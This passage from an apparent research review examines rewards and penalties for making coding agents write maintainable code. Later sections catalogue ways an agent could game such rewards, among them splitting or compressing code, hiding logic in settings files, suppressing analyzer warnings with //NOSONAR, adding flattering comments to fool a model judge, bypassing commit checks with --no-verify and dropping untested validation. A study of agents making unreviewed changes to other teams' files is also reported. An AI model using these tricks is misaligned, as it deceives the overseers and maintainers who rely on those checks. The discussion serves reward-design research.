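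Goel and colleagues also tested whether the size of a block of code could be used to predict that it lay outside every function the developer had changed. Size did no better than guessing, while removing the block and rerunning the tests worked moderately well. They traced 83% of the unneeded code to steps where the agent was writing the fix rather than debugging, and they recommend deleting such code from example solutions before training on them.

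Zhu, Lim and Kan limit their claims to local repair and exclude new features and redesigns, for which a broad rewrite may be intended. For such tasks, the smallest working change may not be the best one. In the download-button example, a reward for small edits would steer an agent away from the refactoring, and perhaps towards the tangled patch.

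## Can the reward cover maintainability as a whole?

A reward for small edits penalizes useful refactoring and padding alike, so covering maintainability as a whole requires measuring something other than size. Researchers and companies have tried both automatic code checkers and models that grade patches much as a reviewer would. Two other possible signals are whether later changes succeed and whether a less capable model can follow what the code does. Both are closer to the extra work that complexity makes for people, but they are largely untried for code.

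### Static analysis

A static analyzer looks for faults in code without running it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined one with unit tests in a method called REAL. The reward is

*r* = *α* × *q* + (1 − *α*) × *f*

where *q* is 1 if the analyzer finds no problem at all and 0 otherwise, *f* is the share of tests that pass, and *α* sets the balance. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For maintainability, the analyzer is MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations, the optional labels that state what kind of value a function takes and returns.

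They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 2,038 self-contained programming problems. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model did on 519 new ones.

| Method | Passes tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
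| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both rewards (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding the quality term did not make this model's code less correct. The MyPy-only reward cut the smallest model's pass rate on the tests from 19.7% to 4.4%, though it otherwise looks nearly as good. In early experiments on another dataset, a model rewarded only for quality learned to return empty code or comments.

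The MyPy column comes from the same checker that supplied the reward. One missing annotation is enough to fail the check, so much of the gain could consist of added annotations, which help a reader but are a small part of maintainability. MyPy could also catch some of the excess code in get_port. If the function's settings are annotated as a dictionary of text, a type checker that looks for unreachable code can flag both checks for None. But the agent writes the annotation, and if it declares that the settings may be None and may contain any value, every branch becomes reachable and the long version passes.

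Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a broader and more gradual score. Their library runs several analyzers that look for excessive complexity, dead code, poor names, security holes and slow loops, among other things. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to *W*, the quality score is

*q* = 1/(1 + *W*)

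The full reward is 0.2 for correct formatting, plus 0.3 times the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 times *q*. A working program with two minor findings of weight 1 therefore scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3 = 0.67, while a program with no findings that fails every test scores 0.7. Zhu, Lim and Kan's edit-size reward has the same problem, since a bulky working fix could score below a failure.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 generated Python problems and compared them with models trained without the quality term. Quality scores rose by 0.112 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.035 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.073 for OLMo 2 1B. Correctness rose for Qwen and Llama but fell from 0.305 to 0.217 for OLMo, as one might expect from a reward that weights quality more heavily than tests.

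Unlike Yao and colleagues, they also had people judge the code. Expert annotators compared 159 pairs of solutions without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the quality-trained Qwen model's solution in 78.6% of them (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that the score rewards something people notice. But the annotators only picked the snippet that looked better, and some pairs may have differed in whether the code worked. The analyzers also let some problems through in the published examples. One solution from the quality-trained model starts by checking whether its input is None or not a list, much like the long get_port, and another calculates a hash that it never uses.

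Other studies have used analyzers in the reward mainly to get working code. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) traces each warning to the tokens that caused it. It reports gains in correctness but no measure of maintainability. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes a graded score from the analyzer Pylint, on the grounds that the properties Pylint checks often go along with correctness.

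*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and found that only 70 measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they targeted. Kadam also reran many of the methods against a simple alternative: the model writes several solutions and an analyzer helps pick the best. At equal cost, the training methods clearly beat this alternative only on the warnings that their own analyzers count.

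### Grading a change in its surroundings

Whether code duplicates an existing function depends on the rest of the project, which the analyzers in these experiments never saw. Cosine, a company that sells coding agents, included it in training. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes how the company trained its model Lumen Outpost, starting from the open model Kimi K2.6. The model proposes an edit inside a reconstruction of the project. After a correctness check, graders lower the reward for four faults:

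- needless branching, nesting or over-engineering
- new code that repeats what an existing internal function does
- unused variables, imports and leftover logic
- departures from the conventions of the surrounding code

They also raise it for minimal patches and for reusing the project's abstractions. For example, in the search-filter task from Needle in the Repo, this reward would favour passing the new filters to the existing checker.

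Lumen Outpost scored 25.4% on Slop-Bench, Cosine's internal benchmark, compared with 19.8% for Kimi K2.6 and 25.0% for GPT-5.5. According to Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026), Slop-Bench includes a language model's verdict on quality, the match with the repository's style, and comments and documentation. These overlap with what the training rewarded. Cosine gives no margin of error, and no formulas or weights for the penalties. The same training also targeted rare programming languages and the model's way of working, so the gain of 5.6 percentage points over Kimi K2.6 can't be credited to the four penalties alone.

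The training didn't reduce correctness overall. On Cosine's benchmark of less common languages, the share of tasks solved within three tries rose from 48.3% to 53.9%. COBOL was an exception, falling from 70.8% to 68.8%. Cosine suspects that the training penalized the procedural style that is normal in COBOL. A two-point drop could be chance, but the difficulty Cosine describes is real, because good structure differs between languages and projects.

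### Reviewer models at larger laboratories

The fullest account from a larger laboratory comes from Xiaomi. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, present GAGAR, in which a second agent reviews all the attempts at one task together. It can read the repository, the patches and the test results, and run checks of its own. It then scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

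| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 0.30 |
| Precise implementation | 0.25 |
| Minimal changes | 0.20 |
| No unintended side effects | 0.15 |
| Consistency with the codebase | 0.10 |

The scores determine a factor *f* between 0.2 and 1 for each passing patch. Training then divides the credit for passing in proportion to these factors, without changing the total. Suppose that, of four attempts at get_port, one makes the short change, one makes the long change and two fail. Subtracting the group's average reward of 0.5 gives each passing attempt +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the grader puts the short change in its top tier (*f* = 1) and the long one alone in its middle tier (*f* = 0.85), the short change gets 1/1.85 = 0.54, the long one gets 0.85/1.85 = 0.46, and the failures stay at −0.5.

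Even a clumsy working patch therefore never scores below a failed one. This follows the advice of Masud and colleagues to use judgements of quality to refine the reward for correct code, not to make up for failures. Keeping the total credit constant also mattered. When Dong and colleagues reduced the credit for weaker patches without giving it to better ones, the agent's attempts more than doubled in length over 30 updates and its test results became unstable.

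Dong and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model, with and without the grader. After 28 updates, the model trained with the grader solved 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks, while the model trained without it solved 50.2%. The run without the grader had reached 58.5% before it deteriorated. The best result with the grader was 63.4%, so the gap between the runs' best results is smaller. On a sample of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 gave patches from the model trained with the grader an average quality score of 4.03, compared with 3.70 for patches from the other model.

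Opus 5 was not the grader used in training, but it applied the same five criteria, and no developers reviewed the patches. The comparison was also made after the other run had deteriorated. None of the criteria directly concerns how easy the code is to change later. The closest is consistency with the codebase, which includes reusing existing abstractions, and it has the smallest weight.

Other published rubrics give maintainability even less weight. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, puts 0.15 of the weight on a minimal patch that fixes the root cause and 0.85 on how well the agent tested its own work. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trained judge that covers diagnosis, verification and how the agent used its tools. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance model that is likewise meant to improve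 the intermediate steps. Cursor's reward for succinct code and good style comes closer to covering maintainability, but the company has disclosed little about it.

A grader as thorough as Xiaomi's is slow. It takes about 600 seconds per group of attempts, and each update uses 128 groups, which adds up to 21 hours of grading, though much of it runs in parallel. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) instead has one agent read the repository and write a checklist before it has seen any solution. A single model call then judges each patch's diff against the checklist. The checklist could state, for instance, that a new filter must go through the existing checker, which a judge could not learn from the diff alone. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that such checklists can reveal unnecessary edits in patches that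 pass the tests.

People can write the criteria too. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what they would merge into their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, so making one batch of 128 training tasks this way would take more than 5,000 hours. The tasks could be reused, but maintainers' standards differ between projects and change over time.

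Users provide another human signal. *The Verification Horizon* describes extracting feedback from what people write to an agent and how they behave while working with it. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one of them. It reflects the burden on the person who asked for the change more closely than any checklist, but it leaves out whoever maintains the code later.

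### Scoring the next change

A reward could measure later work directly, by having someone do it. In practice, that would have to be another agent. For each passing patch *p*, a fixed agent attempts several follow-up changes, and the same agent attempts them starting from the reference patch. The reward might be

*r* = 1 + *β* × min(0, *S*(*p*) − *S*(ref))

where *S* is the share of follow-up attempts that succeed and *β*, which is below 1, is the weight of the penalty. A patch that fails its own tests earns 0. This is a practical version of the bonus for future tasks in the side-effects literature, with the agent's success rate in place of an ideal plan.

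For get_port, the follow-up changes might be to move the default port to 9090, read the port from an environment variable when the settings lack one, and reject numbers above 65535. In the long version, an agent that changes only one of the three 8080s would fail a thorough test of the first change, so the reward can penalize repeated constants without anyone deciding in advance that they are bad. It would also penalize misleading names, missing comments and changed behaviour when they make the follow-up changes fail.

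The second agent has to stay fixed throughout training. If it improved, every patch would seem to become more maintainable, and the stored results for the reference patch would go out of date. The calculation also has to exclude patches that fail the current tests. Otherwise the new term would mostly penalize the same failures again. Much of the 14-point loss that Pan and colleagues measured came from this kind of double counting.

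No published training run appears to use this reward. The paired maintenance experiments come closest, but the average loss in them was only about 5.6 points, so measuring the reward would take a lot of compute.

### What a later-task reward would cost

To detect a difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each condition needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

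runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With both rates near 50% and a gap of 5.6 points, this is 7.84 × 0.5/0.056², or 1,250 runs per condition. The runs on the reference patch can serve for every attempt at the same task, but each new patch needs its own.

An update in Xiaomi's main experiment uses 128 tasks with 16 attempts each, or 2,048 attempts. If half of them pass, measuring every passing patch this precisely would take 1.28 million runs per update.

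Training doesn't need that precision for each patch, because random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose each passing patch gets three follow-up tasks with four runs each. If two patches truly differ by 5.6 points, the better one will score higher about 61% of the time, counting ties as half, which is a weak but usable signal. The follow-up tasks would still require about 12,300 extra runs per update, six times the number of training attempts. At $1 per run, roughly what a checkpoint costs in SlopCodeBench, 50 updates would cost over $600,000. Harder tasks would cost more. On Cosine's benchmarks, each success cost between $7.90 and $28.41, depending on the model. A laboratory running its own models would pay less than these retail prices.

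The 5.6 points are an average, though, and individual patches can do much more damage. In the download-button example, the tangled patch cut the chance of successfully adding a PDF version from 0.7 to 0.3. Detecting a drop of that size takes only about 21 runs on each version of the code. A later-task reward would therefore be much better at catching a patch that seriously hinders one likely change than one that makes every change slightly harder.

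Pairing the runs, so that both versions face the same follow-up tasks, can reduce how many are needed. The number of pairs required is about 7.84 × (*d* − 0.056²)/0.056², where *d* is the share of pairs with different outcomes. If the outcomes were unrelated, *d* would be 0.5 and pairing would save nothing. A *d* of 0.3 requires about 740 pairs, and 0.15 about 370. Pairing saves runs by removing the variation between easy and hard tasks, so it helps much more when comparing two versions of an agent over hundreds of tasks than when judging one patch, where all the runs face the same few tasks and most of the remaining variation is chance.

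In the comparison of clean and messy code, the only difference found was in how much work agents needed. Counting the steps or tokens in a follow-up run might therefore distinguish two patches in fewer runs than recording only pass or fail. It would also come closer to measuring effort, though an agent's effort and a person's may depend on different things.

A laboratory could also run the follow-up tasks for a few thousand patches, then train a model to predict the outcomes from the patches. *SWE-RM* (2025) evaluates a patch on the present task without running it, and adding it to a reward based on tests raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's final reward partway through a run, which could let a laboratory cut follow-up runs short. Predicting whether someone else's next change will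 succeed is probably harder than either, because the outcome depends heavily on what that change is.

### Who chooses the later tasks?

Changes taken from a project's history tend to favour the reference patch. For example, tests that call a helper function by the name the developers gave it would fail an equally good design that names it differently. The follow-up tasks therefore need tests that check behaviour without relying on names the first task didn't specify.

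A language model could write new tasks cheaply, but it might mostly propose additions, such as another file format or another option. Agents trained on these tasks would learn to prepare for additions, even where a project is more likely to drop the feature. Some follow-up tasks should therefore involve removing or simplifying something. For example, a patch that keeps the download button in its own function would score well when the follow-up task is to delete the button.

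The maintainers of a project know best what is likely to change, and a short list of plausible requests would take them less time to write than a full review rubric. The agent being trained shouldn't see the list, or it could prepare for those requests. Even with a good list, this design may miss code that a person finds exhausting, because another agent does the later work and may cope with such code easily.

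### Code that a weaker reader can follow

One response is to use a less capable model as the reader. The research precedent is the prover-verifier game, which *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover is trained to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role, to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. After each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all the previous rounds, so earlier tricks stop working.

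The most effective version shifts the verifier's scores for each batch so that they average zero. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with shifted scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, they earn rewards of 2 and −1. The other two earn −1 whether or not they are correct, because they failed to convince the verifier. A correct but obscure solution therefore earns the same reward as the second solution, which was persuasive but wrong.

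Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the game, people's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round and finally matched their accuracy on the starting model's solutions, even though the prover had become much better at solving the problems.

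This made the answers less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. To reduce the loss, Kim and Lee train one model to solve the problem and another, a translator, to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, the translated solutions 56.9%, and an ordinary prover-verifier game 22.3%. They note that their ordinary game may have done badly partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on people.

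A version for code could give the weaker model a patch and ask whether it contains a bug. A sneaky author would plant subtle bugs. This version could also ask the model what the code does with particular inputs, and a program could check the answers by running the code. Only patches that pass the tests would receive the reward.

The reward would depend heavily on which questions the reader is asked. Suppose the reader has to predict what get_port returns when the settings contain "port" with the value None. The short version crashes, because the default applies only when the entry is missing, and a weak reader could easily answer 8080. The long version handles this case in an explicit branch, so the reader is more likely to answer correctly. On that question, the reward would be higher for the version with the needless checks. Asking only about inputs that occur in the real program would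 avoid this, and so would lowering the reward for code that takes longer to read.

The translator idea is also harder to apply to code than to mathematics. A translation in mathematics is faithful if it ends with the same number, but a rewritten program has to behave the same way on every input that matters, and CodeThread showed that tests cover only some of those inputs.

### Does the reader resemble a person?

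Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people. This depended on the verifier's size. Verifiers built with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked well. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Other settings might have fixed these problems, but a verifier that suits one coding agent may not suit its successor.

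The human test also covered a narrow skill. Judging a short piece of arithmetic in 45 seconds is closer to a quick review than to maintenance, which requires finding the right place in a large project and changing it safely. A small model may handle a popular library well but miss a dependency between two distant files, while a maintainer who has worked on the project for years may have the opposite strengths.

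There is little direct evidence for code. *Back to the Future* (2026) uses language models to predict people's readability ratings, but its development data consist of 17 short Java programs rated by two people. Seven of the programs were written by a model that was told to make the code hard to read, for example by using meaningless variable names. Telling those seven from the rest is much easier than choosing between two competent patches.

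A laboratory could test a candidate reader before training on it. Developers and the reader would get the same pairs of passing patches, answer the same questions about each patch, and make the same small change to it. The reader is useful if the same patches slow down or mislead both it and the developers. On small bug fixes, it would have to beat token edit distance, which is easy to compute and already matched developers' judgements closely. Pairs where edit distance is likely to be wrong, such as the tangled patch and the refactoring, would be more informative.

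## How could a complexity penalty go wrong?

Diff size, complexity scores and model graders are all proxies for the time people will later spend on the code. An agent trained against a proxy may learn to improve the score without making anyone's work easier. It may also leave out work the project needed.

### Lower scores without simpler code

One way to lower a complexity score is to split a complicated function into several simple ones. This is the long version of get_port after such a split:

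```python
def get_port(config):
    return 8080 if config is None else _from_dict(config)

def _from_dict(config):
    return _from_value(config["port"]) if "port" in config else 8080

def _from_value(value):
    return 8080 if value is None else _to_int(value)

def _to_int(value):
    return int(value.strip()) if isinstance(value, str) else int(value)
```

The code behaves as before and still has four conditions, but each is now in its own function, so the highest cyclomatic complexity of any function falls from 5 to 2. A reader has to follow four functions to learn that the result is either the configured port or 8080.

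*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) measured how much of an improvement can come from splitting functions. After each step that changed code, agents got a message listing the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6. A comparison group got the same general advice on clean code but no measurements. The table shows how much lower erosion was with the measurements. The second column of numbers shows the reduction when every function called from only one place is counted as still part of its caller. In Commit0, agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications.

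| Benchmark | Model | Erosion | Erosion, splits undone | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% |
| | GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% |
| Commit0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% |
| | GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% |
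| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% |

In seven of the eight rows, most of the improvement disappears once the splits are undone. However, the recalculation also undoes splits that a careful programmer would make. Chapados and colleagues read the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs and found that in 17 of them the model had divided the code into named concepts that could be tested separately. The drop in branches on SlopCodeBench also shows that some of the simplification was real.

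Training could produce more pointless splitting than this experiment did, because here the message told agents not to create arbitrary one-line wrappers and nobody had trained the models on the score. The Commit0 results count against the claim in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) that a similar score is "difficult to game" because lowering it takes actual refactoring, at least for scores computed one function at a time. Counting branches across the whole change would help, since splitting get_port leaves that count at four.

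An agent can also avoid branches by compressing the code:

```python
def get_port(config):
    return [lambda: int(config["port"]), lambda: 8080]["port" not in config]()
```

This code puts two small functions in a list and uses the result of `"port" not in config` as the index of the one to call. It works and contains no `if`, but it is much harder to read than the short change.

A third trick is to move the conditions somewhere the analyzer doesn't look:

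```python
def get_port(config):
    return rules.resolve("port", config)
```

In this version, a settings file lists what to do when the port is missing, is text or is a number, and an outside library applies those rules. The table compares all five versions, counting only Python code and ignoring blank lines. The token counts exclude the first line of get_port.

| Version | Highest cyclomatic complexity | Branches | Diff size | Tokens |
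|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Long | 5 | 4 | 14 | 56 |
| Split | 2 | 4 | 8 | 75 |
| Compressed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| Rules in a settings file | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The token count catches the split version and the compressed version. But the last version scores at least as well as the short change in every column, even though anyone who wants to change the default port now has to learn how the rules library works. The best fix is to count settings files and new dependencies as part of the change.

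The agent could also suppress the analyzer's warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a repair system that marks false warnings from the analyzer SonarQube with the comment //NOSONAR, which turns off every warning on the line it's on. An agent rewarded for fewer warnings could add the same comment to lines with real faults, so a lab should remove these comments before scoring.

Kadam collects several cases where a score did not reflect the quality of the code. In one study, effectively empty output got a perfect maintainability index. In another, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyzer CodeQL. Kadam also had four models revise their code in response to an analyzer. The number of warnings fell, but a model judge rated the code lower for all four. A complexity term can even fail to reduce the complexity it penalizes. After Zhu, Lim and Kan put a complexity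 score in their model's reward, the model added more complexity.

### Persuading the grader

A model that grades patches could spot the needless split or the list of functions. But it also reads the comments, and an agent could put this one above the long version of get_port:

```python
# Minimal fix: covers every edge case with no redundant branches.
```

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score for a response *y* as

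*J*(*y*) = *r*(*y*) + *B*(*y*) + *ε*

where *r* is the true quality, *B* is the judge's bias towards things like length or claims of correctness, and *ε* is random noise. Suppose the short change deserves 4 points and the long one 3, and the judge gives 1.5 points for a confident comment. The long change with the comment then gets 4.5 and wins. Unlike the noise, the bias favours the comment every time, so training reinforces it.

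*OPD Before RL* (2026) examined responses that claimed to be correct. When the judge regraded them with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, their mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In one training run, all eight responses eventually got full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric could no longer separate better responses to those questions from worse ones.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that rewrites prompts automatically. A judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the system rewrote the prompt to make every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. The judge was also less reliable than it had seemed. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54 repositories.

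Judges make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a judge predicted whether new tests would catch patches that had wrongly passed the old ones. It predicted that they would in 61 cases, but running the tests showed that 30 of those predictions were wrong. Some judges agree with people much more closely than others do. The judge in Kadam's experiments had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings of three software engineers, whereas Kadam cites another whose readability scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's.

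Making the judge quote the code that supports each point should help, as should hiding comments when it assesses structure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for gaming by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's do not, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. A constant difference between the judges' scores is not a sign of gaming, because one may grade more leniently.

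### Leaving out what no test checks

A penalty can also discourage code that the project needs. Suppose a sales report crashes on amounts such as "1,200", because two import functions store None when they can't read a number. The hidden test only checks that the report opens. One fix changes a single line of the report:

```python
total = sum(a for a in amounts if a is not None)
```

The report now opens, but its total leaves out the largest sales. The proper fix adds a function that both import functions call:

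```python
def parse_amount(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The second fix is the right one here, but a penalty on diff size favours the first, which has a diff size of 2 rather than 6. A penalty on branches would favour the second, because only the first adds a condition.

Input validation is the opposite case. A function that transfers money should reject negative amounts, which takes one branch:

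```python
if amount <= 0:
    raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
```

If no test uses a negative amount, a pass/fail reward gives the agent no reason to include or omit a check for negative amounts. Any penalty on branches, however small, gives it a reason to omit the check, so lowering the penalty's weight doesn't solve the problem.

Goel and colleagues' experiment showed that developers' patches contain many blocks of code that affect behaviour no test covers. A complexity penalty could teach an agent to omit these blocks, even when they are necessary, because doing so wouldn't worsen its test results.

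Models already omit logic in some refactoring experiments. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the original code had an average maximum cyclomatic complexity of 4.60. Llama 3.2 reduced this to 2.87, the lowest of any model, but many of its outputs were incomplete or wrong. The best model overall, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, reached 3.29 and passed the most tests.

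More thorough tests are the most direct remedy, and the penalty should exclude test files and documentation so that agents don't cut those. A designer can also penalize only complexity above that of the reference patch. An agent whose patch is already as simple as the reference then gains nothing by dropping the check on negative amounts. An agent whose patch is more complex could still drop the check to offset a needless branch elsewhere.

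### When a refactoring pays for itself

Suppose an agent could refactor some code by changing 200 lines, and this would make every later change to that code 30 lines shorter. After *n* later changes, the net saving is 30*n* − 200 lines.

| Later changes | Lines saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | −110 |
| 6 | 180 | −20 |
| 7 | 210 | +10 |
| 12 | 360 | +160 |

The refactoring has a net benefit only from the seventh change on. It is therefore worth doing in a program that will change twelve more times but not in one that will change three more times, even though the diff is the same in both. A penalty on the current diff counts the 200 lines and none of the savings, so it discourages the refactoring in both programs.

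The number of later changes is usually uncertain. Suppose a project is equally likely to end now or to need 12 more changes. The expected number is 6, so refactoring today loses 20 lines on average. If the team waits for the first change and refactors before the second, it does no refactoring if the project ends and otherwise saves 11 × 30 − 200 = 130 lines, for an average gain of 65 lines. An agent should therefore be more willing to refactor code that has already changed repeatedly, which it can identify from the version history.

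The result also depends on how well the refactoring works. *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers* (2026) reports that GPT-5, working without special guidance on one set of programs, lowered cognitive complexity in 34.9% of cases and raised it in 29.1%. If only two in three refactorings achieved the expected saving and the rest saved nothing, the average saving would be 20 lines per change, and the work would break even only at the tenth change. But much of a refactoring may be moved code, which is easier to review than new code. If the 200 lines take only as much effort to review as 100 new ones, the refactoring saves effort overall from the fourth change.

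A reward based on later tasks needs this number too. The version in the previous section uses the average success rate on follow-up changes, which can be the same whether a project is expected to need three changes or thirty. To reflect the total cost, the weight on that average would have to grow with the expected number of changes.

### Interference, offsetting and the weight

Interference means preventing a change that would have happened anyway, as the gridworld agents did when they took the sushi off the belt. Suppose a project runs a formatter at every commit, and the formatter rewraps 40 old lines in the file the agent is editing. A penalty measured from the starting repository then counts 80 extra changed lines, 40 removed and 40 added. The agent can avoid them by committing with Git's --no-verify option, which skips the formatter and any other checks the project runs before a commit.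 Running the formatter on the starting repository before measuring the penalty removes this incentive.

Offsetting means undoing the effects of one's earlier actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes it as sometimes good and sometimes bad. In its example of good offsetting, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, then closes it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. A coding agent does the same when it removes the print statements it added to find a bug. If the penalty compares only the final code with the baseline, the removed print statements don't count against the agent. A stepwise penalty would count them when the agent added them and give no credit for their removal.

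The harmful kind of offsetting is undoing the task itself, as when an agent put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt after collecting its reward for rescuing it. A coding agent gains nothing by doing this if the tests run on its final code. But if the penalty covers the total complexity of the repository, the agent can offset tangled code for a download button by deleting untested validation elsewhere. Scoring each changed function separately would prevent this.

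The paper also warns against measuring the amount of impact and ignoring its kind. Its example is a chemical plant that minimizes the mass of its waste, and so produces a small amount of toxic waste instead of a larger amount of harmless waste. Diff size has the same flaw. Correcting a misspelled function name in 200 places gives a diff size of 400, but a reviewer can check it quickly. A 20-line change to how a program handles simultaneous requests may take all afternoon to review.

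The remaining difficulty is choosing the penalty's weight. The penalty has little effect if the weight is too low, and the agent does nothing if it is too high. According to the paper, the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm.

Suppose a passing change earns a reward of 1, and each added branch subtracts *λ* whether or not the change passes. A large feature needs 50 branches, and the agent has an even chance of getting it right. The expected reward for attempting it is 0.5 − 50*λ*, which is positive only if *λ* is below 0.01. At that weight, the four conditions in the long get_port reduce the reward by less than 0.04 in total. The agent will keep any speculative check that raises its estimated chance of passing by at least one percentage point. Penalizing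 only the branches beyond the number in the reference patch solves most of this problem, because the 50 branches the large feature needs are then not penalized and *λ* can be higher.

The paper also suggests using the weight to enforce a limit. A designer could decide that changes should average at most two branches more than the reference patch, then adjust the weight during training until they do. Such a limit is easier to discuss with the code's maintainers than a value of *λ*.

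### A penalty on harmful favours

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty for side effects on other teams' code. Two agents work in one repository where each owns some of the files. An agent that needs a change to a file it doesn't own has to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer stops answering. The agent that owns the file can then make the change as a favour, without review. In the test tasks, the obvious change breaks a service belonging to an absent team, and a safe alternative always exists.

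For example, one agent needs product codes padded to 10 characters, while other services rely on the shared function padding them to 8. Without a penalty, the owner changed the width to 10 for everyone. With one, it added an optional setting that kept 8 as the default:

```python
def pad_code(value, width=8):
```

The researchers put the penalty in the agents' instructions and did not use it in training. They told the agents that everyone would lose 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and showed them a running record of their losses. In two other conditions, the agents got feedback instead of a penalty. One listed the failed tests and the files responsible, and the other also named the exact edit that caused each failure. The researchers used GPT-6 Luna and 200 tasks per condition. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

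| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Safe | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Feedback on failures | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Feedback with exact cause | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also prevented some safe ones. In one task, the owner safely extended how long one service kept its logs when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it endorsed the same proposal and left the edit to the absent reviewer. The total number of favours fell, but the number of safe favours rose because the agents often replaced a harmful change with a safe one.

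Feedback on the exact cause prevented nearly as much harm as the penalty and led to 31 more safe favours, probably because it showed the agents what to do differently, while a loss of points only showed that something had gone wrong. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing points, though, because the penalty record also included the number of failed tests. The experiment covers one model, and a penalty used in training might work differently. Even the safe favours bypassed review, so a project may not want more of them.

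A complexity penalty could lead an agent to avoid shared code altogether. The agent might write its own copy of the shared function pad_code, which can't break anyone's service but leaves two functions to maintain.

### Choosing among the remedies

Penalizing only losses relative to the reference patch is the easiest remedy to justify. It stops the penalty from discouraging simpler code and removes most of the conflict over the penalty's weight. But an agent can still game whatever measure of loss the designer uses, and this remedy doesn't reward refactoring that would help later.

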